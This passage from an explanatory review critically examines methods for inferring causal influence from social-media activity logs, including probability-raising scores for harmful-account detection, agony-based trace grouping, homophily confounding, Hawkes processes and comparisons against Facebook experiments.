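- A prima facie causal user of a viral message is a key user of it whose record is better than average. Among all the messages for which this person is a key user, a larger share go viral than among messages in general.

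The second definition introduces a bias because who counts as a key user depends on how far the message eventually spreads. Suppose that viral messages in the invented log reach 200 people each and other messages reach 20. Each viral message then has 100 key users and each of the others has 10, which makes 100,000 key-user places in viral messages and 90,000 in the rest. If people who influence nobody fill these places at random, about 53% of the messages for which they are key users will be viral, far above the overall rate of 10%, so most of these people would pass the test. Counting only the first ten people to post each message would remove this bias.

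The program then gives each prima facie causal user i a score. It looks for related users, who are prima facie causal users of at least one of the same viral messages and posted it after i. For each related user j, it calculates

P(viral | i posts before j) − P(viral | j posts and i has not posted earlier)

and averages the results. This resembles Kleinberg and Mishra's average significance, except that everyone the program holds fixed has posted after i at least once. The score can therefore miss a common cause that always comes first.

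For example, suppose Dana's messages go viral 60% of the time and other people's 10% of the time. Eli reposts half of Dana's messages, with no effect on anyone. Fay later reposts 40 of Dana's messages, including 20 that Eli had already reposted, and 60 messages from other people. Of the 20 that Eli posted before Fay, 12 (60%) go viral. Of Fay's other 80, 18 (22.5%) do. Eli's score is the difference, 0.375, although Eli's reposts have no effect among Dana's messages alone. The program never makes the comparison that holds Dana fixed, because Dana always posts before Eli.

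Shaabani and colleagues add three more scores. The first uses the ratio of the two probabilities instead of their difference. The second, the neighbourhood score, is the average score of the people who count the user as a related user. The third is a version of that average that gives more weight to people who take part in more viral messages. A user can get a high neighbourhood score just by reposting after high-scoring accounts.

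Alvari, Shaabani and Shakarian (2018), in *Early Identification of Pathogenic Social Media Accounts*, calculate all four scores over a series of five-day windows and average them, giving older windows less weight. A window that ended d days ago has a weight of e^(−0.001d), assuming they measure time in days. After 50 days the weight is still about 0.95, so the decay can hardly matter. To choose prima facie causal users, they set the average chance of a message going viral at 0.1 because this worked well in practice, although about 19% of the messages in their data were viral. A user whose messages went viral 15% of the time could therefore count as prima facie causal, despite having a below-average rate.

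### Testing the scores on suspended accounts

Shaabani and colleagues tested their scores on more than nine million Arabic tweets about Islamic State from February to May 2016. These tweets spread about 35,000 messages. The researchers had no list of harmful accounts, so they counted an account as harmful if it had since been suspended or deleted. About 11% of the key users they checked met this criterion.

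| Method | Harmful accounts found | Other accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing bot-detection features | 31,131 | 164,012 | 16% |
| Score based on differences | 27,192 | 36,159 | 43% |
| Weighted neighbourhood score | 14,409 | 7,463 | 66% |
| The same, spreading from top scorers | 4,000 | 1,318 | 75% |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that were harmful. The score based on differences found almost as many harmful accounts as the bot-detection features did, with less than a quarter of the false alarms. The method in the last row started with the highest scorers and added slightly lower scorers who had posted the same messages. It was the most precise but found only about 4% of the harmful accounts.

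These results probably make the causal scores look better than they are, because the bot-detection program had only 40 labelled accounts to start from. *An End-to-End Framework to Identify Pathogenic Social Media Accounts on Twitter* (Shaabani, Sadeghi-Mobarakeh and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with many more labelled accounts. The bot-detection features generally did better than the causal scores. Combining the causal scores with measures of how users and messages were linked worked better than either. With precision held at 90%, the combination found 49% of the harmful accounts, up from 22%.

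In *Less is More*, Alvari, Shaabani and colleagues (2019) chose Suppes' theory for computational reasons and reported much better results. Their program's F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful accounts found, was 0.94 with the causal scores and 0.89 when it instead used account details such as follower counts. However, their sample had the same number of harmful accounts and the same number of ordinary accounts as a sample in the end-to-end study, where F1 was only 0.63 at 90% precision. The large gap between the two studies' results makes it hard to judge how well the causal scores work.

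The scores can also take a lot of computing time. Alvari and colleagues estimate that this time grows with the number of messages and with the square of the average number of people who post each one. The most widely posted message in their data was posted by 9,571 people, who form about 46 million pairs.

Even perfect classification would not show that these accounts made messages spread, because a suspension shows only that Twitter objected to an account. Platforms also rely heavily on users to report harmful accounts, and more people see the accounts that take part in viral messages, so those accounts could be suspended more often even if they did nothing to make the messages popular. The most precise score was the weighted neighbourhood score, which depends on the other accounts an account is linked to. It may be good for finding accounts that work together, but it does not measure their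 influence.

### Grouping messages before learning a graph

Bonchi, Mishra and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Causal Analysis of Social Influence*, tried to recover the influence itself. They saw three limits in Suppes' definition of a prima facie cause:

- If the data mix several causal processes, looking at them all together can hide or reverse a causal relationship, as in Simpson's paradox.
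- The definition ignores social distance, so two people who never interact can count as cause and effect.
- Some prima facie causes are spurious.

They handle social distance by allowing arrows only between people who are connected in the social network. For each song, film or web link, the log gives a propagation trace, with an arrow from each person who took it up to every contact who did so later. They handle mixed processes by sorting the traces into groups in which people mostly appear in the same order. They then remove spurious causes by fitting a penalised network to each group, and call the result a minimal causal topology.

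The program measures disagreement within a group by its "agony". It gives each person u a rank r(u), with lower numbers for people who act earlier, and each arrow from u to v then costs

max(r(u) − r(v) + 1, 0)

The agony of the group is the lowest total penalty that any ranking gives. For example, suppose Ann shares political links before Ben does, while Ben shares music before Ann does. If Ann has rank 0 and Ben has rank 1, the arrow from Ann to Ben has a penalty of 0 and the arrow from Ben to Ann has a penalty of 2. No ranking gives a lower total, so if the limit on agony is below 2, politics and music must go into separate groups.

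Finding the smallest number of groups that stay within the limit is NP-hard, so the program approximates it by building groups through random sampling. This took a few milliseconds on the simulated data, but the guarantee on the number of groups is weak. With groups of up to 100 traces and the faster of the two settings tested, the program could in theory produce about 46 times as many groups as necessary.

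Agony measures conflicts in who acts first, but data can mix different processes without creating any. Suppose two friends, Ann and Ben, each play 80% of jazz songs and 10% of rock songs. Within each genre their choices are independent, and Ann always plays a song before Ben does. With 100 songs of each kind, Ben plays 45% of all songs but 72% of the songs that Ann plays. The traces have zero agony, so agony gives no basis for separating jazz from rock, and the fitted network would probably contain a false arrow from Ann to Ben.

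The method also never tests for probability raising. Bonchi and colleagues argue that because the groups are as large as possible, each will contain plenty of evidence for its causal claims. But a count of how often Ben acts after Ann does not show whether Ben would have acted less often without her. The network-fitting step requires some association between them, but a negative association would also meet this requirement.

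In simulations with 100 people in ten groups, the method recovered causal arrows with an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.98 from 1,000 observations. It was compared only with its own first step, which scored 0.77 to 0.94. As in the tests of Suppes' filter, accuracy includes the arrows that the method correctly left out. Each group had at most 12 people, with causal arrows between no more than half of the pairs, so there were at most 330 true arrows among 9,900 possible ones. If accuracy covers all the possible arrows, a method that reported none would score at least 0.96. More data did not help either, and in one type of network accuracy fell from 0.94 with 500 observations to 0.91 with 5,000.

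Bonchi and colleagues also used real records of songs played on Last.fm, links shared on Twitter and films rated on Flixster. Nobody knew the true influences, so they tested whether the graphs helped predict how many people would take up an item. They trained an existing prediction model on 70% of the traces, once with the whole social network and once with only the arrows their method had kept. The second version made smaller errors on all three sites. This suggests the method removes many useless connections. However, an arrow between two friends with the same taste in films would also improve predictions, even if neither friend influenced the other.

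*Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (2025) applies probability raising to a model of how a system moves from one state to the next, rather than to a log, and looks for states that make a given outcome more likely. Such a model already specifies which states can lead to which others, even if some of its probabilities are uncertain, but no one has a comparable model of a social network's users.

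### Shared tastes, outside news and hidden contacts

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, list several reasons why Ian might jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Joey's example may inspire him, a shared love of thrills may explain both their friendship and their jumping, or the bridge may be collapsing. Stopping Joey would help to stop Ian only if Joey influences him.

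Homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, can look like influence. Suppose that half of all people love thrills and that 80% of friendships are between people who are alike in this respect. People who love thrills post a bungee-jumping video with probability 0.6 and others with probability 0.1, and nobody influences anyone. If Joey posts a video on Monday, the chance that his friend Ian posts one on Tuesday is 0.46. If Joey does not, it is 0.29. Joey's post is therefore a prima facie cause of Ian's. Ian's love of thrills would screen off Joey's post, but the log does not record it.

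In a causal graph, the two posts are connected by this path:

Joey's post ← Joey's taste → friendship ← Ian's taste → Ian's post

Friendship is a collider on this path, so looking only at pairs of friends makes their tastes dependent. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if these tastes are hidden, no amount of observational data can separate influence from homophily without strong further assumptions. Holding Ian's earlier posts fixed doesn't solve the problem, because they measure his taste imperfectly.

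One-sided friendships do not reliably distinguish influence from shared tastes. Some researchers had hoped they would, because if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas shared tastes might seem to work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anyone. In about 77% of them, the difference between the two directions still suggested influence by the person named. This happened because people tended to name friends with more typical tastes, and the effect of taste on behaviour varied along the taste scale.

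Copying between friends can also be mistaken for an effect of character. In another simulation, people chose between two options by tossing a coin and then repeatedly copied their friends. Because similar people were friends, one type of person came to prefer one option. Later in the same run, the preference reversed.

Friends also tend to hear the same news and live in the same places. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats shared surroundings as a separate problem from homophily, because shared surroundings can affect friends who have nothing else in common. Online, the platform can be part of those surroundings. If its ranking system shows Joey and his friend Ian the same video and Joey reposts it before Ian does, Joey will appear in the log to have caused Ian's repost.

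Hidden contacts have a similar effect. Suppose Ann tells Ben and Cal about a concert in private messages, and both then post about it. If Ben posts first, a program that uses only public posts may infer that Ben influenced Cal. Limiting arrows to pairs of friends would not prevent this error if Ben and Cal are friends.

Shalizi and Thomas suggest a test that doesn't look only at friends. It splits everyone into two random halves, checks whether one half's past behaviour helps predict the other half's behaviour, and averages the results over many such splits. If people's tastes affect others only through their behaviour, the average should be above zero only when there is real influence. But the test might need a lot of data to detect influence, and it would not identify who influenced whom.

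### Self-exciting point processes

A more common way to analyse time-stamped posts is the Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes others more likely. It is also called a self-exciting point process. The rate at which person i posts at time t is

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼ(t − s)

where μᵢ is a constant background rate and the sum covers every earlier post, made by some person j at some time s. The function φᵢⱼ describes how much a post by j raises i's rate and how quickly this effect fades.

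Suppose Ben's background rate is 0.1 posts an hour, and each post by Ann raises his rate by 0.4, an increase that halves every hour. Two hours after Ann posts, the increase is 0.1 and Ben's total rate is 0.2. If he posts then, the model gives a probability of one half that Ann's post caused his. *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018) uses this kind of calculation to trace memes to the online communities they came from. *Hawkes Process for Understanding the Influence of Pathogenic Social Media Accounts* (2019) applies the model to the kind of account that Shaabani and colleagues studied.

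A Hawkes process uses the length of each delay, unlike a count of who posted before whom. It also allows Ann and Ben to influence each other, and it divides the credit for a post when several people posted earlier. In its usual form φ cannot be negative, so the model, like Suppes' first condition, excludes causes that make their effects less likely.

The fitted model can still mistake outside news for influence. Its background rate allows for posts with sources outside the data, but only at a steady pace. If news breaks at noon, Ann posts at 12:05 and Ben at 12:10, the model will tend to attribute Ben's post to Ann's influence. *Learning Granger Causality for Hawkes Processes* (2016) interprets the fitted effects as Granger causality, which concerns only prediction. This is a weaker claim than saying Ben would have posted less if someone had stopped Ann from posting.

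Jin and Huang (2025), in *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks*, point out that almost all existing methods assume that the data include every relevant process. Theirs looks for signs of hidden ones. It divides time into short intervals and uses the fact that the number of events in each is approximately a weighted sum of earlier numbers plus noise. A hidden source then leaves a pattern in the covariances, which measure how strongly the counts vary together. In the simplest case, where one hidden source drives four people and nothing else connects them,

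cov(1,3) × cov(2,4) = cov(1,4) × cov(2,3)

The method can find hidden sources even when their number isn't known in advance, but each source must affect suitable people who are in the data. A private message that reached only Ben and Cal would probably leave too little evidence for the method to find it.

### Checking estimates against experiments

Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, compared estimates from activity records with the results of a large Facebook experiment. For a small, random fraction of user-link pairs, Facebook hid stories about the user's friends sharing that link. Users shared the link 0.130% of the time when they saw such a story and 0.019% of the time when Facebook hid it, so seeing a friend share a link made them 6.8 times as likely to share it.

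The observational estimates replaced the users from whom Facebook had hidden a story with users who had simply not come across one.

| Estimate | Sharing after seeing a friend share, relative to not seeing it |
|---|---|
| Experiment | 6.8 times |
| Records, no adjustment | 28.5 times |
| Adjusted for age and gender | About 22 times |
| Also adjusted for past sharing from the same website | 8.9 times |
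| Adjusted for all 3,719 variables | 7.4 times |

The unadjusted estimate was more than four times too high, mainly because people tend to have friends who like the same websites. Adjusting for age and gender hardly helped, but adjusting for a single measure of past behaviour removed most of the error. Adjusting for the full set of variables, which included how often each person had shared links from each of about 3,700 other websites, gave an estimate statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's. Thousands of past choices together seem to have measured people's tastes well, even though each one may be a poor gauge by itself.

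Eckles and Bakshy used 3,719 variables to estimate each person's probability of seeing a friend share a given link, known as a propensity score. They then compared people with similar scores and averaged the results, because they could not have compared people within every combination of the variables. If the variables account for all the confounding, the score does too, so the program can hold the score fixed instead of every variable.

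Suppes' first test would have been correct here without adjustment, since seeing a friend share a link really did make sharing more likely. A score based on differences would also have been fairly close, because the increase was 0.126 percentage points in the unadjusted records and the true figure was 0.111. The ratio was much less accurate because sharing a link without seeing a friend share it is so rare that a small absolute error in its rate changes the ratio a lot.

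This success may not carry over to new or rare behaviour. Past sharing from the same website was the most useful single variable, and no such record exists for a new website. The experiment also measured an average over many people rather than one person's influence on another. Even after seeing a friend share a link, users shared it only about once in 770 times, so a log of activity between two friends would seldom contain enough shared links to measure one's influence on the other.

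Other experiments suggest that influence often depends on several people at once. According to *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026), in a nationwide randomised experiment, people with several active contacts took up a behaviour more often than they would have if each contact had influenced them independently. A program that tests one pair of people at a time could find only a weak effect for each contact and miss how strongly the contacts reinforce one another.

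Conclusions about influence also depend on which effect researchers measure. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) randomly varied the comments under a racial justice organisation's Facebook posts, which reached about a million people in the United States. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and link clicks by 15% to 43% compared with no comments, while supportive comments had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations to the organisation. Researchers who measured only engagement would conclude that critics had helped the organisation's posts, and would miss the harm to its cause.
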